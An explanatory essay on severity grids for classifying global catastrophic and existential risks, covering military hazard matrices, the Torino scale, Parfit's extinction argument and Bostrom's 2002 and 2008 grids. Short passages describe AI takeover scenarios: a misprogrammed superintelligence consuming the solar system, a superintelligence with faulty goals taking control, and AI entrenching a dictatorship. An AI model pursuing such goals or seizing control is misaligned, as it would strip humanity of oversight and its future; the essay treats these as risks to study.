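# Scope-and-severity grids for classifying global catastrophic and existential risks

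## What severity scales are and how harms were ranked before 2002

A scope-and-severity grid is a diagram that sorts risks by how many people they would affect and how badly. The best-known examples come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who published three versions between 2002 and 2013, one of them with the astrobiologist Milan Cirkovic. Each version has existential risks in the top corner. These are risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Ranked categories of catastrophe have since appeared in AI companies' safety policies and in legislation. Each category has to be checked individually to determine whether it came from Bostrom's work or only resembles it.

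People graded harms by severity before scope-and-severity grids existed. By 2002, American military engineers had been doing so for decades, and astronomers had recently adopted a scale for asteroids.

### Probability, magnitude and categories

Analysts usually define risk as probability multiplied by magnitude. The geographer Seth Baum opened his 2009 review of Bostrom and Cirkovic's book on global catastrophes with this formula. Suppose a dam has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing this year and would drown 10,000 people if it failed, for an expected loss of ten lives. A road on which ten people are certain to die this year has the same expected loss, so the two risks are equal under the formula.

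The formula requires a single number for magnitude, which is often hard to determine. A contaminated reservoir might give a million people a day of stomach cramps, or it might kill forty. Ranking these outcomes on one scale requires deciding how many days of cramps are as bad as one death. An analyst can postpone that decision by splitting magnitude into breadth and depth, recording the first outcome as broad and shallow and the second as narrow and deep. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) made this split, calling breadth "scope" and depth "intensity", and kept probability as a third dimension.

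A scheme can go further and replace the numbers on each axis with named categories such as "local" and "global", which lets it include risks with too little data to quantify. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, point out that nobody has a rigorous way to estimate the probability of a serious biological terrorist attack in the coming decade. They argue that considering only risks that can be studied rigorously would mean ignoring many of the largest.

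Splitting harm into scope and severity loses much of the ranking. Two risks in the same box look equal even if one is a thousand times worse. Risks in different boxes have a clear order only if one is at least as high on both axes, so the cramps and the forty deaths can't be ranked until somebody decides how to weigh scope against severity, which the split had allowed the analyst to avoid. The box in the top corner is highest on both axes, so it outranks every other box without that decision, as long as probability stays out of the comparison.

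Named categories of this kind form an ordinal scale, which ranks items without measuring how far apart they are. Finishing places in a race are ordinal because they show that the winner beat the runner-up, but not by how much.

### The military's four categories

The US Department of Defense issued its first system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882, in July 1969, and made a safety programme mandatory for all products and systems it procured. According to Smith's *Update on Revisions to MIL-STD-882* (2008), the Department added probability levels only in 1977, to accompany its long-standing severity categories. The Department's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977) gives short definitions of the four categories. A catastrophic hazard may cause death or the loss of the system, a critical one severe injury or major damage, and a marginal one minor injury or damage. A negligible hazard will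 cause none of these.

When Bostrom drew the first grid, the edition in force was the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000), which attached thresholds to the same four words. "Catastrophic" now covered death, permanent total disability, a loss of more than $1 million, or severe and irreversible environmental damage that violated the law. "Critical" covered permanent partial disability, injuries that put at least three people in hospital, or a loss of more than $200,000. "Marginal" covered injuries that caused a lost workday, and "negligible" covered injuries that did not.

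The Department then crossed severity with probability in a risk matrix, a table whose rows and columns are ordinal categories and whose cells show how much priority each combination deserves. Its example ranks the twenty combinations from 1, the most serious, to 20:

| Probability over the system's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (above 1 in 10) | 1 | 3 | 7 | 13 |
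| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | 2 | 5 | 9 | 16 |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | 4 | 6 | 11 | 18 |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | 8 | 10 | 14 | 19 |
| Improbable (below 1 in a million) | 12 | 15 | 17 | 20 |

An engineer finds a fault that could kill a crew member, with a chance of about 1 in 10,000 over the life of the aircraft. The fault belongs in the "remote" row and the "catastrophic" column, which gives it a value of 8. That value determines who may accept the risk. In the Department's example, the acquisition executive may accept risks with values from 1 to 5, the executive officer one level down may accept those from 6 to 9, and the programme's own manager may accept those from 10 to 17.

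The numbers in the cells are ranks, so a hazard ranked 4 is not twice as bad as one ranked 8. The rows also cover unequal ranges of probability. The "remote" row spans a factor of a thousand, while the two rows above it span a factor of ten each. Risk analysts have found more serious faults in such matrices, but a ranking is enough to decide who must sign off on a hazard.

The four categories mostly measure depth, and a single death is enough to reach the highest one, catastrophic. A crash that kills the pilot therefore falls in the same category as an explosion that kills a thousand people, or an accident that hurts nobody but costs $1.1 million. Breadth enters only through the rule about three people in hospital and a remark that assessors may also consider how many people are exposed. This is sensible for a manager deciding whether to redesign a fuel valve, because any fatal fault calls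 for attention, but it doesn't help anyone compare a fatal fault with a famine.

In both editions of the standard, the Department advised that severity alone is generally enough in the early stages of design, when engineers can still remove a hazard altogether and have little basis for estimating its probability. Bostrom's grids also leave out probability and plot only scope and intensity. The 1977 edition graded a hazard by its worst potential consequence, while the 2000 edition used the "most reasonable credible mishap". These may be similar for a faulty valve, but for a pandemic or a nuclear war the credible outcome can be a bad year and the worst can be human extinction. A scale that grades only the credible outcome would seldom register extinction.

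The standard is still in use. In *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, the defence procurement guide AcqNotes dates the current text to September 2023.

### The Torino scale

In March 1998, after reports about an asteroid called 1997 XF11, the *New York Post* ran the headline "Kiss your asteroid goodbye". Richard Binzel, a planetary scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had been working for several years on a way to tell the public how much concern such an object deserved. MIT News reported in *MIT researcher creates scale to assess Earth-asteroid close encounters* (1999) that an International Astronomical Union workshop in Torino adopted his scale in June 1999, and that the Union endorsed it the following month. Every known asteroid scored zero on it at the time.

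The Torino scale runs from 0 to 10. Binzel's paper *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale* (2000) derives the number from two estimates, the probability of a collision and the kinetic energy of the object, which stands in for the damage it would do. An object's number can change as observers refine its orbit, and for most objects it falls to zero. In the current wording, given on NASA's *Torino Scale* page, level 1 is a routine discovery, levels 2 to 4 merit the attention of astronomers, and levels 5 to 7 are threatening but uncertain. The last three levels are for collisions that are certain: 8 for local destruction, 9 for regional devastation, and 10 for a global climatic catastrophe that "may threaten the future of civilization as we know it". Level 10 impacts happen once in 100,000 years or less often.

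Because the scale combines probability and damage in one number, it can rank a smaller disaster above a larger one. A large object that poses an unprecedented but uncertain threat of global catastrophe is a 7. A smaller object that is certain to hit and could destroy a single locality is an 8, although impacts of that size may happen as often as every fifty years. This order can be defended as a guide to how alarmed people should be, but it puts the worse outcome lower. Binzel acknowledged that a problem with several dimensions can't be translated perfectly into one. The number also leaves out how soon the impact would come, so the paper recommends always reporting the date alongside it.

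The first version worked badly even as a guide to alarm, and the wording of each level turned out to matter about as much as the calculations behind it. When the wording changed in 2005, MIT News reported that critics had complained the scale was frightening people. Binzel called this the opposite of what he had intended.

Once a collision is certain, the asteroid scale sorts by breadth (local, regional, global) and gives little information about depth, while the military categories do roughly the reverse. Together, they come close to the two axes of Bostrom's grids. But engineers and astronomers built these scales for their own purposes, and the resemblance is poor evidence of borrowing.

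### Parfit's three outcomes

Neither scale separates a disaster that kills nearly everyone from one that kills everyone. An asteroid would be rated 10 whether it left one person in a hundred alive or nobody. Both outcomes would fall in the same military category as the crash that killed the pilot.

Near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive at the time, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He argues that the neglected difference between the second and third outcomes matters most.

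Everyone can agree that the second outcome is worse than the first and the third worse than the second. Parfit asked which of the two gaps is larger, and he thought the second was "very much greater". He expected most people to choose the first, which is ninety-nine times the size of the second if only deaths count.

The reason is what the survivors would go on to do. Parfit wrote that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and that civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If those billion years were a day, 5,000 years of civilisation would take less than half a second. A war that kills everyone would prevent the rest of this history, which the survivors of a war that kills 99% could resume.

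Parfit expected two groups to agree. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the total of happiness, would object to the vast reduction in the happiness that could have existed. Others care little for totals and value the sciences, the arts, and progress towards a just world community, which the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick called "ideal goods". They would object because the highest achievements of these kinds probably lie in future centuries. A reader can therefore reject utilitarianism and still reach Parfit's conclusion.

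Carl Sagan and Richard Turco, two of the scientists who studied nuclear winter, reached much the same conclusion as Parfit while assuming a future a hundred times shorter. In a passage quoted in the essay *A simple argument for the badness of human extinction*, they suppose that humanity lasts another 10 million years, a typical span for a successful species, with roughly its present population and lifespan. The total number of human lives would then be about a quadrillion. A nuclear war would directly kill about a billion people, so they conclude that extinction would be something like a million times worse.

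The conclusion depends more on two assumptions than on the length of the future. The first is that the surviving 1% would recover. If a war that killed 99% also ended civilisation for good, most of the loss would lie between peace and that war, and the two wars would differ less. The second is that lives which never begin count as a loss. Bostrom and Cirkovic concede that how much worse an existential catastrophe is than a lesser global one "depends very sensitively" on the weight a person gives to possible future people. Parfit had not settled that question either, and in the same chapter he admits that he failed to find a principle of beneficence that could handle choices affecting who will exist and how many.

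Parfit's guess about public opinion has held up better. Researchers put a version of his comparison to 1,251 members of the British public, as reported in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. One group compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everybody. Most ranked these from best to worst in that order, but fewer than a quarter thought the difference between the second and third was greater than the difference between the first and second. Few thought so even though the last step involved many more deaths than in Parfit's version, where the lesser catastrophe kills 99%.

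Working scales had no place for the distinction, which is perhaps not surprising. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) recounts that scientists did not agree on any mechanism that could wipe out humanity, apart from the eventual running-down of the universe, until the second half of the twentieth century. Nuclear weapons changed that, and in 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might put an end to the human race. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* had been running its Doomsday Clock since 1947, with midnight standing for global destruction. But the clock shows how near the world is to disaster, and midnight covers both Parfit's second outcome and his third.

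A scale can capture Parfit's second gap only if it separates harms that humanity could recover from and harms that it could not, and has some way to count the generations that a catastrophe would prevent, which a death toll leaves out. Bostrom's grids addressed these requirements in stages. His 2002 grid crosses three levels of scope with two of intensity, and he called the cell for harms that are both global and terminal "existential risk". In 2008 Bostrom and Cirkovic expanded the grid to twelve cells, adding a row for harms that reach future generations and a wider class of global catastrophic risks that includes the existential ones. Bostrom's 2013 grid divides future generations more finely, reserving its highest human level of scope for harms to all or almost all of them, and replaces "terminal" with "crushing".

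## The six-category grid of 2002

Bostrom was a philosopher at Yale when the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published his paper *Existential Risks* in March 2002. The term "existential risk" seems to have entered the field with this paper, according to the essay *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*. The grid appears near the start, and most of the rest of the paper covers particular ways humanity's future could go wrong.

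### The six cells

Scope, the size of the group at risk, has three levels in Bostrom's grid: personal, local and global, where a global risk affects the whole of humankind and its successors. Intensity, meaning how badly the harm would affect each individual in the group, has only two. An endurable risk may cause great destruction, but people can recover from the damage or find ways of coping with it. A terminal risk would annihilate its targets or cripple them irreversibly. Crossing the levels gives six categories:

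| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | X (existential risk) |
| Local | Recession in a country | Genocide |
| Personal | Your car is stolen | Death |

In the version now on his website, Bostrom has replaced "death" with "fatal car crash". This is a better example, because everybody dies but only some people die in crashes. Ageing poses a similar problem globally because it kills everyone alive without ending humanity, and the 2008 grid had to account for it.

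The rows are broad. Harm to a village and harm to a country of a billion people both count as local, and a plague that spared one remote island would not strictly be global. The columns are more informative because they separate harms by whether the victims can recover. Parfit's war that kills 99% of people is endurable if the survivors eventually rebuild civilisation and terminal if they never can, although the death toll is the same.

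### What "terminal" covers

A "terminal" risk can either annihilate its victims or permanently take away their chance to live the kind of life they aspire to. For a single person, Bostrom's examples are death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime in prison. For a people, they are permanent enslavement and genocide, which he notes had already destroyed several Indian nations. For humanity as a whole, he defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

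Intensity is supposed to measure how badly each individual fares, but in the upper rows of the grid the harm is to the group. Suppose technology stops advancing for good at today's level. Each person born afterwards might live about as well as people do now, so no individual is crippled, yet Bostrom counts this as an existential disaster because humanity would never reach its potential. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, points out that the 2002 paper defines the term in more than one way. The cell in the grid and the formal definition both cover extinction, but only the formal definition, which Bostrom follows, covers cases like this one.

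The phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" avoids problems that simpler wording would cause. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) first considers the simplest candidate, the extinction of the human species, and shows why it fails. If *Homo sapiens* evolved into a different species that was just as intelligent and sentient, the old species would be extinct, but nothing terrible would necessarily have happened. Replacing "human species" with "intelligent life on Earth" doesn't work either, because people might have moved to other planets and be thriving there. And the end of life from Earth should still count as a catastrophe even if an unrelated alien civilisation survives.

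Greaves also points out that humanity will inevitably die out, if only because the universe will run down, so only premature extinction can be the catastrophe. Bostrom's 2002 definition does not contain the word "premature", which he added later. But elsewhere in the paper he says that a civilisation that lasts until it exhausts the universe's resources has not suffered an existential disaster, since it could have realised a good part of its potential.

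"Drastically" has no numerical threshold. For a definition based on lost value, Greaves suggests that the cut-off might be a loss of 90% of the value of humanity's future, though 50% would also be reasonable, and regards the vagueness as appropriate to a vague concept. That seems right for a philosopher's definition, but the vagueness would make it harder to decide whether a particular loss qualified.

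### Tyrannies and nuclear wars

Bostrom classifies a world war fought with conventional weapons as a global endurable risk, along with a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from either. He adds that the empire could be a local terminal risk for persecuted ethnic groups. One event can therefore belong in several cells, depending on which group the analyst considers.

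If the same empire lasted forever, it would move to the top corner. It might be no crueller in its first ten years than the empire that fell, and its subjects could not be certain which of the two they lived under. Greaves discusses this problem with an example called "Secret lock-in". A dictatorship takes over the world, and people organise a resistance, hoping to overthrow it within their lifetimes. Only the inner circle knows that advanced AI has made the regime permanent. It seems natural to say that the catastrophe happened at the takeover, and that people who later discovered the truth would be learning about a catastrophe rather than suffering a new one.

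One response is to classify an event by what eventually happens, in which case a tyranny can be classified for certain only in retrospect. The other, which Greaves leans towards, is to classify it by how much of the expected value of humanity's future it removes, given the evidence. A takeover that was very likely to be permanent would then count as an existential catastrophe even if a lucky revolt ended it. Bostrom did not choose between these in 2002. His definition is about permanent outcomes, but his treatment of risk depends on what people have reason to believe at the time.

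Bostrom says that a war between India and Pakistan would not be an existential risk because it would not permanently destroy humanity's potential, although it might be a local terminal risk for the cities under attack. The consequences of an all-out war between the United States and the Soviet Union, however, "might have been persistent enough to qualify as global and terminal". People who knew the situation well thought such a war quite likely, and Bostrom cites President Kennedy's reported estimate that the chance of a nuclear war was "somewhere between one out of three and even".

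Bostrom did not claim to know whether such a war would have finished humanity. The climatic effects were uncertain, future arms races could produce even larger arsenals, and survivors reduced to Stone Age conditions might die out later. More importantly, he held that a risk is existential as long as we can't be sure that its outcome wouldn't be. This rule is very broad. Nobody can be sure that a war between India and Pakistan would stay between them, so by the same standard it ought to be an existential risk too, though a much smaller one. He seems to have used the worst outcome to classify the larger war but the most credible outcome to classify the smaller one.

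Later estimates put most nuclear wars on the endurable side. 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons*, a profile for people choosing careers, puts the chance of a nuclear war in the next hundred years at something like 20–50%, and the existential risk from nuclear war over the same period at around 0.01%. Other estimates of that existential risk run from 0.005% to 1%. Taken at face value, the profile's own figures imply that only about one nuclear war in 2,000 to 5,000 would be existential. Nuclear war still belongs in the top corner under Bostrom's rule, but the diagram cannot show how small a share of nuclear wars would be existential.

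### The first atomic test and the missing dimension

The diagram does not show probability, although Bostrom remarks that it can be superimposed on the two axes. He uses the term to mean "the best current subjective estimate" of how likely the bad outcome is. His clearest example is the first detonation of an atomic bomb, in July 1945, which he calls the first man-made existential risk.

Edward Teller raised the fear at a 1942 meeting in Berkeley that a fission bomb might heat the air enough for atomic nuclei in it to fuse, according to Wiescher and Langanke (2024) in *Manhattan Project Astrophysics*. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction would spread through the atmosphere.

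Physicists on the bomb project worked through the calculation. Three of them summarised it in a 1946 report, after the test, and found that the hot air would always lose more energy to radiation than the reactions supplied. Where the physics was uncertain, they had deliberately assumed the more dangerous value. Even so, they asked for further work, because the argument was complex and its experimental basis was poor.

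Scientists on the project disagreed about whether any risk had remained by the time of the test. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* recounts a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck about a conversation with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. She wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, rejected this in the 1970s. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities," he wrote, "it is simply impossible."

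Bostrom accepts that the first atomic bomb test could not have ignited the atmosphere and still calls it an existential risk. Objective risk depends on how the world is, and the test posed none in that sense. But people have to decide using what they know, and if they can't tell whether something is dangerous, it is risky for them. This is a sensible guide to action, because an engineer who skips a bridge inspection takes a risk even if the bridge is sound.

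The answer then depends on whose estimate counts and when. To a physicist at Berkeley in 1942, before anyone had done the calculations, the bomb was an existential risk. To Compton in 1945, if Buck reported him correctly, it was a tiny one, and to Bethe it was none. Greaves distinguishes a person's actual degree of belief from the probability that the person's evidence supports, which may be hard to work out. Bostrom's formula has elements of both, since "subjective" suggests the first and "best" the second. By the second standard, a physicist's fear would not have made the bomb an existential risk if it rested on a mistake in his calculations.

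Because the grid leaves out probability, it can't show which of two risks in the same cell deserves more attention. Bostrom says that, other things equal, a risk is more serious if its probability is substantial and if human action can make a large difference to that probability. Atmospheric ignition and nuclear war both go in the cell marked X. By July 1945 atmospheric ignition was unlikely, and the physicists could have prevented it by calling off the test. Nuclear war was far more likely and much harder to prevent.

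Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He called this a subjective opinion and gave no time frame. He also thought the subject would deserve serious attention even at 1%.

### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

The top corner contains very different disasters, so Bostrom divided it into four classes. He took their names partly from T. S. Eliot's lines about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". Three of the definitions refer to posthumanity, his word for a society of technologically enhanced beings who live much longer than we do and have much greater physical and intellectual capacities.

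| Class | What happens | Examples from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate | Nuclear war, an engineered virus, an asteroid impact |
| Crunch | Human life goes on but can never reach posthumanity | Civilisation collapses and lacks the easily mined fuel to rebuild; a stable world government halts progress |
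| Shriek | Posthumanity arrives, but in an extremely narrow form compared with what was possible and desirable | One uploaded human mind gains overwhelming power and imposes its own preferences |
| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses almost everything of value | Competition eliminates everyone who spends resources on anything but expansion |

Bangs are "terminal" in the sense of annihilation, and crunches and shrieks in the sense of crippling. Whimpers can be terminal in either sense. Bostrom counts the conquest of a vast future civilisation by hostile aliens as a whimper, because it would end in destruction but take too long to be a bang.

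Bostrom ranked the eleven bangs roughly by how likely each was to cause extinction, and offered the order as a basis for discussion rather than a firm claim. "Badly programmed superintelligence" is fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear holocaust, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody shuts down. An engineered biological agent is fifth, and runaway global warming is last. In his example of a badly programmed superintelligence, the makers give the machine a mistaken goal. Asked to solve a mathematical problem, it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. He thought a conventional war between humans and robots of roughly human ability, the version familiar from the mass media, was extremely unlikely.

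The four classes sort outcomes, so a single cause, such as superintelligence, can appear in several of them. A superintelligence with faulty goals that takes over without exterminating everyone counts as a shriek. So does a world run by a small group of people who control the first superintelligence and shape the future around their own peculiar values. In a note to the crunches, Bostrom says that a machine that holds humanity back indefinitely would also be a shriek, unless it were too limited to count as a form of posthumanity. He still wants superintelligence early, because it could help reduce other dangers, whereas having nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

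Bostrom gives his longest argument for the last whimper in the table. Uploaded minds and machine intelligences could copy themselves almost instantly, so they would evolve far faster than biological humans. Some would spend part of their resources on what Bostrom calls hobbies, things that people value but that bring no competitive advantage. Others would spend everything on growth and gradually displace the hobbyists, who would eventually die out unless property rights held almost perfectly across cosmic distances. A society could protect the hobbyists by taxing everybody else, but it would then lose ground to societies that didn't. Bostrom concludes that the only escape may be a singleton, his term for a single decision-maker at the highest level, which could be a democratic world government. He calls this argument a suggestive narrative rather than a proof.

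Sorting disasters into these classes requires value judgements, though this is not obvious from the words "global" and "terminal". Bostrom acknowledges that nobody can say which futures are shrieks without knowing what is desirable, and he leaves open what is. If a desirable future has to include as many as possible of the people now alive, then even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years from now would be an existential disaster, because almost all of them would be dead. Bangs depend on a value judgement too. He assumes that being alive is not worse than never existing, and says that if it were, voluntary extinction should not count as a disaster.

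The crunch category rests on the most contentious judgement. It includes "technological arrest", in which the step to posthumanity proves too difficult. Bostrom says it follows that a humanity without advanced technology would have no chance of avoiding existential disaster. Someone who hopes that our descendants will live much as we do, only more kindly and for a very long time, would call that outcome a success. Bostrom thought crunches much less probable than bangs, so his practical advice depends little on them. His definition of existential risk does depend on the judgement behind them, because it measures loss against a particular idea of what humanity could become.

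### Reasons for a separate class

Bostrom argued that existential risks differ from other hazards in more than size and need a different kind of management. His first reason was that nobody can learn to handle them by trial and error. Societies usually wait to see what goes wrong, limit the damage and do better next time, but an existential disaster would leave no chance to do better.

This follows from the grid, but only from both axes together. When a driver dies in a crash, other drivers and car makers can learn from it. After a genocide, which is terminal for one people, other peoples can still pass laws and set up courts. A global recession hurts everyone, but they can all still learn from it. Only a harm that is both global and terminal leaves nobody to learn from it, or nobody who could use the lesson to repair the loss.

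By this argument, people cannot learn from the disaster itself, but they can still learn a good deal from smaller disasters of the same kind. Bostrom noted that small meteor impacts help scientists estimate how often large ones occur, and that the measures which contain limited epidemics would also reduce the risk of an existential pandemic. He saw no such precedent for most of the serious risks.

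Bostrom concluded from this that governments would have to anticipate new threats and act to prevent them despite the expense and moral drawbacks. In an extreme case, he argued, a powerful country or coalition should be ready to use force against a nation that refused to regulate a technology capable of destroying the biosphere. He assumed that the danger could be predicted with confidence. Forecasts of unprecedented disasters are seldom that good, and a preventive war based on a mistaken one would itself be a catastrophe. The grid helps explain why waiting can be fatal, but it provides no way to judge whether a prediction is reliable enough to act on.

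His next reason was that humans have not evolved biological or cultural defences against such risks. This is partly true by definition, since no living person has survived the extinction of humanity. Bostrom also argued that, apart from rare impacts from space, there were probably no significant existential risks before the middle of the twentieth century, and that our instincts and institutions developed in response to wild animals, epidemics and wars. Whether those habits would fail against a new kind of threat is an empirical question, and he had only weak evidence. He suspected that films and novels make people overestimate dangers that produce good stories relative to duller ones in which everyone suddenly dies. But he called the research on biases in estimating risk ambiguous, and warned against applying its findings about personal risks to existential ones.

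Some of the other reasons apply equally outside the top corner. Reducing existential risk is a global public good: everyone benefits whether or not they pay, so each country is tempted to leave the cost to others. The same is true of protecting the ozone layer, whose thinning Bostrom put in the endurable column. The need for international action also comes from scope alone. His appeal to future generations depends on an ethical premise about how much their welfare counts, and the 2002 grid has no row for them.

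In 2002, Bostrom complained that scholars had written more about the habits of the dung fly than about existential risks. This neglect was a good reason to pay the subject more attention, but it would no longer apply once enough people did, without changing where the disasters belong in the grid.

### "Ripples" and the meaning of "endurable"

For comparison, Bostrom lists disasters such as Chernobyl, both world wars, the Black Death and AIDS. He writes that, tragic as they were for the people immediately affected, even the worst are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. He reasons that none of them much changed the total amount of human suffering or happiness, or determined humanity's long-term fate. The passage later drew ethical criticism.

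When he introduces global endurable risks a few paragraphs earlier, he writes that calling a risk endurable is "evidently not to say that it is acceptable or not very serious". He describes the conventional world war and the ten-year Nazi-style empire as extremely horrible. A reader who takes "endurable" in its everyday sense will misread half the grid, because the column heading means that humanity as a whole could recover, however much the victims suffered.

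The qualification leaves open how much weight endurable disasters should get when they compete with existential ones for money and attention. Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok: maximise the probability of an okay outcome, where any outcome that avoids existential disaster is okay. Applied strictly, the rule reduces the six cells to two, the one marked X and everything else, and the decade-long empire counts as okay. Bostrom did not want people to apply it strictly. He called it a prima facie suggestion and said there are clearly other moral objectives, but he thought reducing existential risk should be a dominant consideration for anyone acting out of concern for humankind as a whole.

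The claims behind the "ripples" sentence are also weaker than they sound. Whether a disaster significantly changed total human suffering depends on the total used for comparison, and almost any disaster looks small beside the whole of history. The claim about humanity's long-term fate is harder to check, because an endurable disaster can set off a terminal one. The Second World War, which Bostrom lists among the ripples, was the reason for building the atomic bomb, and so for the test that he calls the first man-made existential risk.

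## The 2008 grid and the definition of global catastrophic risk

In 2002, Bostrom distinguished existential risks from all other risks. In 2008, he and Cirkovic grouped them with less severe disasters in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 22-chapter volume on dangers ranging from comets to totalitarian governments. In the introduction, they ask whether these topics belong in one book, or whether the project is as unfocused as a volume on gardening, matrix algebra and the history of Byzantium.

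They give two kinds of reason for studying these risks together. First, some of the disasters work in similar ways. Asteroid impacts, huge volcanic eruptions and nuclear war would all fill the atmosphere with soot and fine particles and cool the climate, so a larger reserve of grain would help after any of them. The world then held about two months' supply. Second, people who study dangers one at a time may fixate on whichever has caught the public's imagination, or adopt a precaution against one that makes another worse.

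### Twelve cells

The new diagram crosses four levels of scope with three of intensity. Bostrom and Cirkovic added a column on the left for "imperceptible" harms, which are barely noticeable, and a row at the top for "trans-generational" ones, which affect the present population and "all generations that could come to exist in the future". They also loosened the word "global". In 2002 it had meant the whole of humankind, and now it means a large part of the human population, so a plague that spares one remote island can count. These are their examples for the three lower rows:

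| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Global warming by 0.001 °C | Spanish flu pandemic | Ageing? |
| Local | Congestion from one extra vehicle | Recession in a country | Genocide |
| Personal | Loss of one hair | Car is stolen | Fatal car crash |

Human extinction belongs in the terminal cell of the trans-generational row. The endurable cell beside it is for damage that every later generation would feel but could live with. Bostrom had listed threats to biodiversity as global endurable risks in 2002, but a serious loss of species would fit better in the new row, because an extinct species is lost to everyone born afterwards.

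Global catastrophic risks are those in the four cells at the upper right of the grid, which are at least global in scope and at least endurable in intensity. Existential risks are in the extreme corner of those four cells. The 2002 paper contrasted existential risks with global endurable ones, but under the 2008 scheme both are global catastrophic risks. Bostrom and Cirkovic also changed the vocabulary, using "severity" for the seriousness of a risk as a whole, made up of its scope, intensity and probability.

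The imperceptible column shows that broad scope alone does not make a catastrophe. Warming of a thousandth of a degree, for example, affects everyone but does no noticeable harm. Small harms can still add up. If one extra car delays 10,000 drivers by two seconds each, they lose more than five hours in total, and the diagram provides no way to compare that loss with the theft of a single car.

The Spanish flu shows how the other two columns differ. It killed at least 20 to 50 million people, but only about 2 to 3% of those who fell ill, and the world recovered. Parfit's war that kills 99% of people is harder to place. Under the 2002 wording, it was endurable if the survivors eventually rebuilt civilisation. In the 2008 grid, it fits the global terminal cell because it would kill a large part of the population without ending the succession of generations. Parfit's other war, which kills everyone,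 would go one row higher. Bostrom and Cirkovic do not discuss Parfit's comparison in connection with the diagram.

### The problem of ageing

Ageing closely fits the wording of the 2002 grid's category for global, terminal risks. In that grid, a global risk affects the whole of humankind and its successors, and a terminal risk leaves its victims dead or irreversibly crippled. Ageing kills everyone who does not die of something else first. But it does not meet Bostrom's formal definition of an existential risk, because people have children before they die and intelligent life continues.

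The 2008 grid resolves the conflict by moving existential risk up a row. Ageing stays in the global terminal cell because it ends every individual life but doesn't stop new generations from following. To belong in the cell above and count as existential, a harm must also prevent or severely harm future generations. A virus that made everyone infertile would be existential even if it killed nobody, because no future generations would be born.

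In the ordinary sense of "affecting" a generation, ageing affects all generations, because today's children will grow old, and so will theirs unless medicine prevents it. Keeping ageing out of the top row requires either taking "affecting" to mean harming a generation as a whole, such as by preventing it from existing, or assuming that people will eventually find a cure.

The definition of existential risk had also changed in a way that complicates the example of ageing. The 2002 definition was about humanity's potential, but the 2008 one covers extinction or a permanent and drastic reduction in "quality of life (compared to what would otherwise have been possible)". Because of the comparison in brackets, cases such as permanent technological arrest still count, even if people go on living as well as they do now. But if humanity could abolish ageing and never did, someone who greatly valued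 longer lives could argue that this was an existential catastrophe too. That may be why "Ageing" has a question mark in the diagram, though Bostrom and Cirkovic do not explain it.

They also do not explain why they added the row. The usual explanation comes from Torres, who wrote in January 2015, without citing a source, that ageing had "prompted Bostrom to expand his typology". Two weeks later, in *A New Typology of Risks*, Torres (2015) only suspected that this was the reason, and objected that the new row mixed time with space. When Bostrom redrew the diagram in 2013, he left ageing in the global row and dropped the question mark.

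Torres's guess is plausible, since the 2002 wording misclassified ageing. But the row was also useful for Bostrom's argument for giving existential risks priority, which depended partly on future generations. The first grid had included humankind's successors in its global row, and the new one gave them their own row.

### Ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars

Bostrom and Cirkovic admit that "global catastrophic risk" has no sharp definition. They use the term loosely for a risk that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. They exclude a disaster that causes 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of economic damage, such as a major earthquake, but include one that causes 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of losses, such as an influenza pandemic, even if some region escapes unharmed.

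The two reference points differ by a factor of a thousand, and the editors deliberately left the boundary between them vague, writing that a precise cut-off "does not appear needful at this stage". In his review, Baum turned the upper reference point into the boundary, describing global catastrophes as events that cause roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, or more. This is more definite than the original, which leaves open whether an earthquake that killed two million people would count. The vagueness did little harm in the book, because its editors only had to choose topics, but later writers of laws and company policies needed usable numbers.

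Both reference points equate one death with a loss of $1 million. Bostrom and Cirkovic do not mention this rate, which probably comes from the use of round numbers. The choice of unit affects which risks rank as most severe. Bostrom and Cirkovic describe a 2007 report in which the World Economic Forum asked business leaders, economists and academics to rate risks over the following ten years. The most severe risks in dollars were a collapse in asset prices and a retreat from globalisation, while the most severe in deaths were pandemics, disease in the developing world, and wars between or within states. A definition that accepts either measure includes both financial crashes and pandemics.

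By the higher standard, global catastrophes have happened many times. The editors' list, which they call very partial, includes:

- the An Shi Rebellion in China (756–763) and the Taiping Rebellion (1851–1864)
- the Black Death in Europe and the Spanish flu
- the two world wars and the Nazi genocides
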